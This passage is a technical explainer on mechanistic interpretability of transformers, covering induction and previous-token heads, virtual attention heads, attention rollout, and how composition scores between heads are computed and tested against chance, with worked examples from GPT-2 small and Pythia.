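The simple account does worst on the queries, which it takes to come straight from the token embedding. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 explain most of the shortfall. They attend mainly to the current token and to earlier copies of it. At a later " Democratic", for instance, head 0.2 attends to every " Democratic" in the text. First-layer heads see only token embeddings, so attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the token itself. These heads write a second version of the current token into the stream, and the induction heads read that version into their queries. This is Q-composition, but what it carries is the identity of a token and not a position. (The model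 keeps position out of the stream, so pointer arithmetic isn't available to it.)

The keys fall short partly because head 0.0 isn't a pure previous-token head. When the apostrophe in "I've" takes up two tokens, the head attends from "ve" back to "I". After "a" or "an" it tends to attend two tokens back, and at a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself.

The highest figure in the last column, 91, comes from a weak hypothesis that lets four first-layer heads run untouched. The 89 in the last row is more informative because its hypothesis says more about what those heads do. Chan and colleagues had also asked some of the researchers behind the standard account to guess the result for the simple version, and their guesses were roughly right. So the 35% was not very surprising to people who knew these heads well, although the two-head account often appears without that qualification.

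### Larger models

A small model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has a similar set of heads, with two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a current-token head that the paper counts as part of the circuit. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker in large models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this evidence as mainly behavioural, showing that heads attend and copy as induction heads should but not how they find the right position.

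Ablations partly fill the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure* zeroed the outputs of all induction heads in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to predict synthetic sequences. Performance fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped sharply in the largest, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This shows that the induction heads matter, but not what they depend on.

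*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the dependence by ablating eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three models and measuring how often each model's top prediction on repeated sequences was right.

| Model | Before | Previous-token heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

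Only the Pythia result is convincing evidence that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, though the paper takes this as confirmed in all three models. OLMo's accuracy was only 1% before ablation, so ablation could barely lower it. In OLMoE, the random ablation also removed most of the accuracy.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced the connections between heads more closely, by changing what they pass to one another along particular routes. The prompts gave four sums whose answers were one too high, and the models had to continue the pattern. In Llama-2 7B, seven previous-token heads in layers 27 to 30 worked together with six "function induction" heads in layers 29 to 31, which carry over the rule of adding one where an ordinary induction head would copy a token. The results for Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B were largely consistent. The circuit still has two steps,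 but each step uses a group of heads instead of a single one, and the previous-token heads are near the end of the model. On this task, one of the seven previous-token heads attended from an answer to the equals sign of a different example instead of to the previous token.

Previous-token heads can also be sensitive to content. *Weights Read and Write Features*, which splits a model's weight matrices into small interpretable components, examined head 4.11 of GPT-2 small at "went" in a sentence about John. The head's attention to "John" depended on components that respond to names, and ablating them suppressed the previous-token pattern. Among other things, the head wrote a general signal at "went" that this position follows a name. A later head that reads this signal into its keys could match on the kind of token that came before, as well as on the token itself.

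## What is a virtual attention head, and how much do virtual heads matter?

An induction head uses an earlier head's output to determine where it attends. In V-composition, the earlier head's output is part of what the later head moves, and the two together form what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. The model stores no separate weights for the virtual head, which exists only because the later head reads what the earlier one wrote.

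### Two heads in a row

We take both attention patterns as given and call them A1 for the earlier head and A2 for the later one. At each position j, the earlier head adds Σ_k A1_jk W_OV1 x_k to the stream. The later head applies its own OV matrix to everything in the stream at j, including this addition, and averages over j with the weights A2_ij. The part of its output at position i that came through the earlier head is therefore

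Σ_j A2_ij W_OV2 (Σ_k A1_jk W_OV1 x_k) = Σ_k (A2 A1)_ik (W_OV2 W_OV1) x_k

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of an ordinary head, with the matrix product A2 A1 as its attention pattern and W_OV2 W_OV1 as its OV matrix. The later head is on the left because matrices act from right to left. Each row of A2 A1 is a weighted average of rows of A1, so its entries are never negative and sum to one, as in any attention pattern.

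For example, if both heads put 0.8 of their weight on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one, there are four routes to "cat" in "the old grey cat".

| Later head goes from "cat" to | Earlier head goes from there to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "grey" | "old" | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| "grey" | "grey" | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| "cat" | "grey" | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| "cat" | "cat" | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

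The virtual head puts 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the token one back and 0.04 on the current token. The 0.32 is the sum of the two routes that end at "grey". Neither head alone attends two tokens back.

The virtual head moves information only if the later head's OV matrix responds to what the earlier head's OV matrix writes. Let e1, e2 and e3 be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the earlier head turns e1 into 3·e2 and the later head turns e2 into 2·e3. The product of the two OV matrices turns e1 into 6·e3, so one unit of e1 at "old" becomes 0.64 × 6 = 3.84 units of e3 at "cat". If the later head's values respond only to e1, the product is zero and the virtual head moves nothing, even though the pattern A2 A1 is unchanged.

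All of this holds for one text at a time, because the model computes A1 and A2 separately for each text. The earlier head may also have helped shape A2 through Q- or K-composition, but the definition of a virtual head takes A2 as given and describes only how information then moves.

### Every path to the logits

We can apply the same algebra to a whole attention-only model. Elhage and colleagues write a head's action on the stream as A ⊗ W_OV, which means that A mixes positions while W_OV acts on the vector at each position. Two such actions in a row multiply side by side, (A2 ⊗ W_OV2)(A1 ⊗ W_OV1) = (A2 A1) ⊗ (W_OV2 W_OV1), which is the virtual head again. In a two-layer model, each layer passes the stream on unchanged and adds its heads' outputs, so the logits are the tokens multiplied by

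(Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id + Σ_g A^g ⊗ W_OV^g) (Id ⊗ W_E)

where g runs over first-layer heads and h over second-layer heads. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path from a token to the logits. With 12 heads in each layer there are 13 × 13 = 169 of them.

| Path | Term | Number |
|---|---|---|
| direct, through no head | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
| through one head, of either layer | A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E | 24 |
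| through two heads | (A^h A^g) ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E | 144 |

Each term contains a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which a source token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token, before the attention weight scales it. The direct path can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one, because it moves no information between positions. The 144 terms in the last row are the virtual heads.

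If we record the attention patterns on one run and force the model to reuse them on a second, the logits become a linear function of the tokens and exactly equal the sum of the 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention patterns. They note that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same set of paths while studying the expressive power of attention networks.

### Attention rollout multiplies patterns only

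Attention rollout, an older technique, also multiplies attention patterns across layers, and its output is easy to mistake for the pattern of a virtual head. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to trace a classifier's decision back to its input tokens. Attention weights in higher layers are a poor guide to this because the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens. Rollout averages the patterns of all heads in each layer, mixes the average equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices from the bottom layer to the top.

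For a model with one head per layer, two layers of rollout give

(½A2 + ½Id)(½A1 + ½Id) = ¼A2 A1 + ¼A2 + ¼A1 + ¼Id

These are the four paths of the expansion above, each with a weight of a quarter and without any OV matrix. For the two heads in our example, rollout assigns 0.16 to the token two back, 0.48 to the previous token and 0.36 to the current one. Rollout gives the same figures whether the product of the OV matrices is large or zero. When a layer has several heads, the average also gives every pair's pattern the same weight, which hides important virtual heads among unimportant ones. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve, which also depends on value and output projections, normalization and MLP layers.

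Rollout can still be useful as a rough measure of which inputs matter. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder to see how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a pretrained model fine-tuned for sentiment, they compared against input gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout.

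Neither model masks later tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method favours the start of the text in models that do. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six language models, three of which mask later tokens. In these plots, attention concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and different texts produced nearly the same plot.

*From Transformer to Biology* (2024) used rollout to examine a two-layer transformer for the game Pac-Man. It reports that the product of the two layers' attention patterns had a much smaller norm than either pattern alone, and that dropping the product barely changed the rollout score. This is weak evidence against two-step movement, even in that model, because a small norm can mean that the product spreads its weight widely. A row of 225 equal weights, one for each of the model's input positions, sums to one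 but has a norm of only 1/15. The norm also doesn't measure what the OV matrices carry.

### What MLP layers and normalization do to the product

The two-layer models in the expansion have no MLP layers, and the algebra ignored normalization. GPT-2 has both.

An MLP layer between the two heads does not change the product W_OV2 W_OV1, and the later head still reads the earlier head's output directly from the stream. But the MLP layer also reads that output, along with everything else at the position, and adds a nonlinear function of the total to the stream. The later head's values then contain the earlier head's signal both directly and in a changed form that no fixed matrix describes. The MLP layer could even write the negative of the earlier head's output, in which case the two would cancel and the later head would pick up nothing from the earlier one, however large W_OV2 W_OV1 was.

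Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also trace routes through MLP layers. They fix each neuron's activation at the value the model computed on a given text, then work backwards from a prediction, dividing each neuron's share of the credit among the components that fed it. In GPT-2 small, one route they report runs from the embedding of a repeated name through the MLP layer of layer 0 and into the values of head 8.6. Such a route is specific to one text, whereas the product of two OV matrices is the same for all texts.

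Normalization changes the pattern of the virtual head. Before the later head reads position j, the model divides the vector there by its standard deviation, s_j. The weight on source k becomes

Σ_j A2_ij A1_jk / s_j

which is no longer an entry of A2 A1, because the division depends on the position in the middle. Suppose that s is 2 at "grey" and 1 at "cat". The routes through "grey" lose half their strength, and the weights on "old", "grey" and "cat" go from 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.04. The earlier head's read and the final step before the logits bring in further factors of the same kind.

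Any other component that writes at "grey" can raise s and so weaken the virtual head, even if it writes along directions that neither of the two heads reads. The clean product therefore gives the form of the connection, but finding its strength requires the factors from an actual run. Chen and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant and accept that this makes their split inexact.

### Many virtual heads, few free choices

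In GPT-2 small, each pair of heads in different layers forms a virtual head. Virtual heads can also combine three or more heads, each from a different layer.

| Heads in the chain | Choices of layers | Choices of heads in them | Number of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 2 | 66 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 220 | 1,728 | 380,160 |
| 4 | 495 | 20,736 | 10,264,320 |

Elhage and colleagues observe that the number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of two-head chains grows with its square and the number of three-head chains with its cube. They conjecture that large models make use of these chains. An ordinary head has a whole attention pattern and, in GPT-2, 64 dimensions for carrying information. This is wasteful for a job that conveys very little information, such as detecting from earlier pronouns whether a text is in the first or third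 person, or from earlier verbs whether it is in the past tense. A virtual head could do such a job without a dedicated head.

Chains can also express things that would be awkward for one head. A head that attends to the start of the current clause, followed by one that attends to a sentence's subject, might yield "the subject of the previous clause". Elhage and colleagues report that they often see heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend exactly two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already supply the useful information from the token two back. The observation fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, since that token may seldom be useful enough to need its own head. Some of their models also have a first-layer head that spreads its attention over the last several tokens, which does part of what a two-back head would do.

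A model can do less with virtual heads than their number suggests. All 9,504 two-head chains in GPT-2 small come from the same 144 patterns and 144 OV matrices, and each head takes part in 132 of them, one for every head in another layer. If training adjusts a head's OV matrix to improve one chain, the other 131 change too, and so does the head's direct effect. A useful chain therefore has little downside only when it suits heads that already exist for other reasons, or when the changes it requires do little harm elsewhere.

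### Measuring paths by their length

Thousands of virtual heads may matter together even if each one is too weak to notice, so Elhage and colleagues wanted to remove all of them at once. They couldn't set a virtual head to zero directly, because it is a term in an expansion and never appears as a separate activation. Their term-importance algorithm instead runs the model several times and controls what each head can read.

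1. Run the model on a text as usual and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Let each head compute its output and save it, but add zeros to the stream instead. Every head now reads only the token embeddings, and the loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 to the stream in place of the new ones. Save the new ones. The loss now covers the direct path and single heads, with no chains.
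4. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These contain chains of two heads. Each further repetition allows chains that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths that the new run adds.

A toy model shows why this works. It has one position, one head per layer and a stream that holds a single number, which starts at 1. The earlier head multiplies what it reads by 0.5, and the later head multiplies what it reads by 0.4.

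| Step | Earlier head reads and saves | Later head reads and saves | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, saves 0.5 | 1, saves 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, saves 0.5 | 1.5, saves 0.6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 4 | 1, saves 0.5 | 1.5, saves 0.6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 |

In step 3, the later head has read the earlier head's output, but the stream still receives its old value of 0.4. The chain reaches the final stream only in step 4, when it adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The result, 2.1, matches the model's output on a normal run.

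An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² paths, about 23 trillion, but the method needs only 14 runs to group them all by length.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the virtual heads as a group had a "pretty small marginal effect" on the loss. They concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path and single heads, especially those in the second layer. The bug in their composition scores doesn't affect this result, because the algorithm that measured the effect doesn't use those scores. Most V-composition scores are also lower than randomly oriented matrices would give, which also suggests that virtual heads matter little in this model.

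The finding doesn't make composition unimportant in that model. Steps 2 and 3 force the attention patterns from the full run in step 1, which K-composition has already shaped. An induction head therefore keeps attending to the right token in step 2, even though nothing from the previous-token head reaches the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the test concerns only V-composition, and suggest that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- and K-composition.

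This measurement could also understate the importance of virtual heads. If a chain of heads and a single head supply the same useful information, the improvement is attributed to the single head, because its run comes first. The loss is also averaged over many tokens, so a chain that helps a great deal on one token in ten thousand would barely change it. The small jobs described in the conjecture might help in this way.

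### Evidence from trained models since 2021

Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads may matter much more in larger models. Published evidence is thin, and work from 2025 and 2026 adds little direct measurement. That work consists of findings about some individual links between heads, one result from a very small model, and a method that avoids the question.

*Talking Heads* describes a value link from head 3.0 to head 7.9 in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues recovered links of the same type, from heads that detect a repeated name to the values of S-inhibition heads, on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. In these examples, one head does pass on what another has brought. But they come from a single, heavily studied task, so we can't tell from them how much the model's general performance depends on such chains.

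The largest effect comes from the smallest model, which has two layers of one head each. Adhikari (2025) trained it on a symbolic version of the IOI task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. Each sequence has a start marker, three names (two of them the same) and a final marker, where the model has to give the name that occurs only once. Adhikari then subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time.

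| Input that no longer contains the first head's output | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| queries | about 100% |
| values | about 93% |
| keys | about 27% |

The attention patterns suggest how the values come in. At the third name, the first head attends to the two earlier names, and which of them it favours depends on which one repeats. The second head then attends from the final marker to the third name, among others, and picks up what the first head left there. (The paper's abstract puts the composition down mainly to queries and keys, but by its own ablation the values matter far more than the keys.)

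This result is only weak evidence about language models. The stream has eight dimensions and each head can read all of them, so the second head almost inevitably reads the first one's output. The training data consist of the 60 possible sequences. Subtracting the first head's output also removes whatever that head copied from a position to itself, so the 93% covers more than movement in two steps. Adhikari also found that a single layer with two heads, which can't compose, solves the task perfectly. V-composition was therefore only one way to solve the task, though Adhikari suggests that training may find it easily.

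In large models, the number of chains of heads is an obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. An earlier method by Kamath and colleagues held attention patterns fixed and summed over every chain between two features. The total included virtual heads, but researchers could not tell from it which ones had contributed. Their 2025 method extracts features from the residual stream at every layer and links only features in adjacent layers, so each step passes through at most one head. They mention searching for the important chains as a possible problem for future work.

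In one of their examples, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is "(B) 1945". They suspected that one head copies the letter B onto the token "1945", and that a later head finds the correct answer there and carries the letter to the end of the prompt. Together, the two heads would form a virtual head in a production model. The interventions they describe for this prompt change the features that mark an answer as correct, where the heads' keys read them. The results confirm that these features steer the model's choice, but don't establish whether the letter moved in two steps.

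## How is a composition score computed from the weights?

Each kind of composition depends on a product of two fixed matrices, with the writer's OV matrix on the right and one of the reader's matrices on the left. The composition score measures how large this product is relative to the two matrices. Elhage and colleagues define it with Frobenius norms, where W_OV1 belongs to the writer and W_QK and W_OV2 belong to the reader:

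- Q-composition: ‖W_QKᵀ W_OV1‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV1‖)
- K-composition: ‖W_QK W_OV1‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV1‖)
- V-composition: ‖W_OV2 W_OV1‖ / (‖W_OV2‖ ‖W_OV1‖)

The query, key and value composition scores all have the form C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where W is the writing head's matrix and R is the reading head's. The score lies between 0 and 1. By default, Elhage and colleagues also subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, so some of the values they plot are negative.

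### An average of squared cosines

The singular value decompositions of R and W show what the score measures. Suppose R reads along input directions v_k with strengths σ_k, and W writes along output directions u_l with strengths s_l. Let θ_kl be the angle between v_k and u_l.

1. A signal that W writes along u_l and R reads along v_k comes out multiplied by s_l σ_k cos θ_kl.
2. The directions on the outer ends of the product are perpendicular unit vectors, so they don't affect its norm. The squared norm ‖RW‖² is therefore the sum of σ_k² s_l² cos² θ_kl over all k and l.
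3. The squared norms of R and W are the sums of the σ_k² and of the s_l². We divide by both.

This gives the identity that Wang uses to interpret the score:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is direction k's share of the reader's total squared strength, and q_l is direction l's share of the writer's. Each set of shares sums to one, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. C² is high when the directions the writer writes along most strongly are the ones the reader reads most strongly.

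For example, take a stream with d = 4 and perpendicular unit vectors e1 to e4. The writer writes along e1 with gain 2 and along e2 with gain 1. The reader reads e1 and e3 with gain 1 each.

| Reader's direction (share) | Writer's direction (share) | Squared cosine | Contribution to C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 (0.5) | e1 (0.8) | 1 | 0.4 |
| e1 (0.5) | e2 (0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| e3 (0.5) | e1 (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
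| e3 (0.5) | e2 (0.2) | 0 | 0 |

The squared score is 0.4, so the score is about 0.63. The squared cosines between a unit vector and four perpendicular axes sum to one, so a randomly oriented direction has an average squared cosine of 1/4 with any given axis. A weighted average of these squared cosines also has an expected value of 1/4, which is the chance level for the squared score. In d dimensions, the expected C² is 1/d, whatever the gains. The example is above chance, but how far above chance a score must be to be statistically significant is a separate question.

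In GPT-2 small, 1/d is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. The highest scores one can expect are well below 1, because a score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one and to share their single direction. If two heads share all 64 of their directions with the same gain on each, C² is 1/64 and the score is 0.125.

### Computing it at head width

Multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices takes about 450 million multiply-adds. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads and three products per pair, for a total of about 10¹³ multiply-adds. For Pythia-6.9B, storing the QK and OV matrices of all the heads would also take 137 GB, but the graphics card Wang used has 32 GB of memory.

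Wang avoids this by never building the large matrices. For K-composition, we can group the product as

W_QK W_OV = W_Qᵀ (W_K W_O) W_V

The middle part, X = W_K W_O, is only 64 × 64, and it is the only place where the reader's weights meet the writer's. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix M is the trace of MᵀM, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries. A trace doesn't change when we move a factor from one end of the product to the other. Moving one factor of W_V in this way leaves only 64 × 64 matrices:

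‖W_QK W_OV‖² = tr(Xᵀ g_Q X g_V), with g_Q = W_Q W_Qᵀ and g_V = W_V W_Vᵀ

Each head's g matrices need to be computed only once (g_K has the same form as g_Q, and g_O is W_Oᵀ W_O). The formulas for the other two kinds of composition differ only in which of the reader's matrices appear.

| Composition | X, from the reader's and the writer's weights | Squared norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Q | W_Q W_O | tr(Xᵀ g_K X g_V) |
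| K | W_K W_O | tr(Xᵀ g_Q X g_V) |
| V | W_V W_O | tr(Xᵀ g_O X g_V) |

In each row, g_V and the W_O inside X come from the writer. The denominators follow in the same way from ‖W_QK‖² = tr(g_Q g_K) and ‖W_OV‖² = tr(g_O g_V).

The result is exact. The largest computation for each pair is X, which takes about 3 million multiply-adds, 144 times fewer than the direct product. On one consumer graphics card, Wang's code computes all the head-to-head scores in 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B. Wang's full map also includes MLP neurons and the embedding matrices. It covers 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small, which takes 15 seconds, and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, which takes 11 minutes.

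### The error in the 2021 paper

Elhage and colleagues had also written a library for multiplying low-rank matrices cheaply, and it contained a bug. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but not the Frobenius norm. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then AB has norm 1, while BA is zero. The library moved factors inside the norm itself. (In Wang's method, the factor moves inside the trace of MᵀM, where this is allowed.)

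For K-composition, the intended quantity was

‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖

with W_Q and W_K from the reader and W_O and W_V from the writer. The library computed one of these instead:

‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖ or ‖W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O‖

Both contain the product W_V W_Qᵀ, which doesn't appear in the intended quantity. This product compares the directions that the writer's values read with those that the reader's queries read. The faulty score was therefore large only if these directions matched and the writer's output also matched the reader's keys.

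A pair of rank-one heads shows the difference. The writer reads a unit vector a and writes e1. The reader's keys respond to e1, and its queries respond to a unit vector q. The intended norm is 1 for every a and q, because the reader's keys respond to the vector the writer writes. The faulty norm is the absolute value of the dot product of a and q, so it is 1 if a and q are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

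In an induction head, a and q should match because the previous-token head's values and the induction head's queries both read the identity of the repeated token, so the faulty score stays high. Another head might have queries that read the current word's part of speech and keys that read the identity of the word before the source. This head also depends on a previous-token head through its keys, but the faulty score would largely miss it. In their correction, Elhage and colleagues say that the bug made the score respond very strongly to induction heads "while filtering out other kinds of composition".

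The bug affected a single diagram. In the original version, the only significant composition was K-composition with one first-layer head, the previous-token head. In the corrected version, that composition is as important as before, but there is more composition overall, mainly between two of the induction heads and another first-layer head. The correction weakens the original paper's interpretation of the diagram, that most heads take no part in composition.

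### Changing the denominator

One early alternative divides the same numerator, ‖RW‖, by the largest value it could take if one of the two matrices were rotated freely. It reaches that maximum when the reader's strongest direction lines up with the writer's strongest, the second with the second, and so on. The square of the maximum is Σ_k σ_k² s_k². In the example this is 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5, so the squared score becomes 4/5 = 0.8. Two heads that share all their directions, in the same order of strength, now score 1 instead of 0.125.

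The drawback is that the chance level depends on the gains. It is 0.5 in the example and would be different for another pair, so we could no longer compare raw scores against one baseline. Wang rejects a similar denominator because it gives the highest possible score when R and W are both the identity matrix, although the two matrices then interact equally along every direction and so show no selective alignment. The original score puts this pair exactly at chance.

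### Leaving out half of each head

A simpler score uses only the matrices that write to and read from the residual stream between the two heads. For Q-composition it is ‖W_Q W_O‖ / (‖W_Q‖ ‖W_O‖), where W_Q belongs to the reader and W_O to the writer. Yamagiwa and colleagues use it as a baseline for their own measure. The numerator is the norm of X from the table above, so this score leaves out the two g matrices that weight X.

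Those matrices carry information, however. Suppose a head's W_K reads e1 and e2 with equal gain, but its queries never match the e2 part. A writer that writes only along e2 then has no effect on the head's attention scores. The full K-composition score for this pair is 0, while the score computed from W_K and W_O alone is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Wang uses W_QK as the reader's matrix because its singular values already reflect how strongly the queries respond to each key direction.

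### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues discard the gains altogether. Each head reads or writes through a 64-dimensional subspace, and they measure how much two such subspaces overlap. Counting the dimensions that the subspaces share fails on trained weights, because a slight change in either subspace can change the count. For example, if two planes share a line, tilting one of them slightly may drop the count from 1 to 0.

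The Projection Kernel replaces the count with a sum that changes smoothly. We find the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Then we find the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen, and continue until we have one angle for each of the m dimensions. These are the principal angles θ_1 to θ_m, and

PK = cos² θ_1 + … + cos² θ_m = ‖UᵀU′‖²

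where the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The value runs from 0 to m. If the subspaces share n directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it is n.

The Projection Kernel of two random m-dimensional subspaces has an expected value of m²/d, which is 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 in GPT-2 small. In the example, the writer's subspace is spanned by e1 and e2 and the reader's by e1 and e3. They share one of their two directions, so the Projection Kernel is 1, exactly its chance value of 2²/4, but the squared composition score of 0.4 is above its chance level of 0.25. This difference comes entirely from the writer's gain of 2 on the shared direction, since with equal gains the squared composition score would be PK/m² = 0.25.

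### The objections to the plain score

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. For heads of width 64, the weighted average has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms, which they sorted by size for the five highest-scoring pairs of each kind in GPT-2 small. For many of the pairs, the largest 10 to 100 terms made up most of the squared score. For the Projection Kernel's own highest-scoring pairs, its terms fell off more gradually.

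Strong directions that the reader doesn't read can also hide a connection. Suppose the writer's gain on e2 in the example rises from 1 to 10. The reader doesn't read e2, so it receives the same signal along e1 as before, but the writer's much larger norm lowers the squared score from 0.4 to 0.019. The Projection Kernel is still 1. Something like this may happen in GPT-2 small, where OV norms grow with depth and V-composition scores tend to be lower for pairs with a larger denominator (rank correlation −0.39).

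One reason to keep the gains is that they describe how much signal gets through. The Projection Kernel gives a direction with a gain of 0.01 the same weight as one with a gain of 10, and Wang notes that trained heads often have an effective rank much lower than 64. Two heads could therefore share many directions that carry almost no signal. But the gains measure how strongly a head responds to an input along each direction, not how often such inputs occur. The Frobenius norm averages over inputs spread equally across all directions, and Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real stream vectors aren't spread this way.

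Another objection is that the score can change while the product RW stays the same. This happens if we stretch the writer's output along some direction and shrink the reader's input along it by the same factor. In the example, doubling the writer's gain on e1 to 4 and halving the reader's to 0.5 lowers the squared score from 0.4 to 0.19, which is below chance. This matters less for a real GPT-2, because layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that depends on every coordinate, so we can't stretch the stream this way without changing the model. The Projection Kernel generally changes too, because stretching tilts any subspace that isn't aligned with the stretched direction.

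Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that scores change substantially under weight preprocessing, which rewrites a model's matrices without changing its output. Wang's version folds the fixed parts of layer normalization into the matrices that read the stream. Ignoring mean subtraction, if the learned rescaling multiplies the third coordinate by 3, the reader's gain on e3 in the example goes from 1 to 3. Its share on e1 drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the squared score from 0.4 to 0.08. Preprocessing also removes the part of each writer's output that mean subtraction would delete at the next read. This leaves the product RW unchanged but shrinks the writer's norm, which raises the score.

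The model applies this rescaling every time it runs, so the preprocessed matrices are closer to what a head reads. The sensitivity is therefore more a reason to preprocess the weights before computing a score than a reason to abandon the score. It also makes a score hard to interpret unless we know which weights it came from. Wang uses preprocessed weights, while Yamagiwa and colleagues use the original ones in their main comparisons, so we can't compare values from the two papers directly.

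Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the Projection Kernel and the composition score largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are −0.25 for Q-composition, −0.11 for K-composition and 0.19 for V-composition. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair can enter the group by scoring high on only one measure. But researchers usually look only at the highest-scoring pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines which connections they find.

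## How large must a composition score be to mean something?

Even two unrelated heads get a composition score above zero. Random directions in a 768-dimensional stream are almost never exactly perpendicular, so any head's output overlaps a little with what any other head reads. This is why Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices in 2021. They also wrote that most heads compose much less than random matrices do, but that remark accompanied the diagram that contained the bug, so it needed checking with correct scores.

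Judging a single pair also requires knowing how much the scores of random pairs vary around their average. A score 0.01 above the average could easily be chance if random pairs often differ from it by 0.02, but is unlikely to be chance if they rarely differ from it by even 0.001.

### Chance level and spread

In August 2026, Wang replaced the sampled average with the exact chance level and added the spread of chance scores. The calculation keeps the gains of both heads as trained and randomly rotates the writer's directions relative to the reader's. The chance level for the squared score is 1/d, whatever the gains.

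The chance level of the score itself is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, where d is 4,096. A score of 0.03 is therefore below chance in GPT-2 small but almost twice chance in Pythia-6.9B.

Unlike the average, the spread depends on the gains. Using p_k and q_l again for each direction's share of the reader's and the writer's squared strength, we can write Wang's variance as

Var[C²] = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σ p_k² − 1/d) × (Σ q_l² − 1/d)

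The sum Σ p_k² measures how concentrated a head is. It is 1 if a single direction has all the strength and 1/64 if 64 directions share it equally. The z-score is the distance from chance in standard deviations:

z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var[C²]

In the earlier four-dimensional example, the squared score was 0.4, against a chance level of 0.25. The reader's shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the writer's are 0.8 and 0.2, so the sums of their squared shares are 0.5 and 0.68. The standard deviation is then 0.11 and z is only 1.4, so an overlap like this is unremarkable in four dimensions.

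Real heads have more directions, so most of the chance variation averages out. The table shows the formula's results for two heads in a 768-dimensional stream, each with its strength spread equally over some number of directions.

| Directions per head | Score at which z = 2 | z for a score of 0.05 | z for two heads with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.037 | 45 | −49 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 5.3 | −5.7 |
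| 1 | 0.071 | 0.65 | −0.7 |

A score of 0.05 is far outside the range of chance for two broad heads but unremarkable for two heads that each use a single direction. Two single-direction heads also can't score significantly below chance, because a score of zero is only 0.7 standard deviations below the chance mean.

Trained heads fall between these cases. Wang took heads 4.7 and 8.10 of GPT-2 small, rotated one against the other 4,000 times and recorded the scores. They formed a nearly symmetric bell curve, whose mean and standard deviation matched the formulas. The trained pair had a z of 15.7, and a pair with the same gains and no overlap would have had −36. From these two figures, the raw score works out to about 0.043, against a chance level of 0.036. This difference is far too large to be an accident of orientation, even though it looks negligible on the raw scale.

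### Seven models against chance

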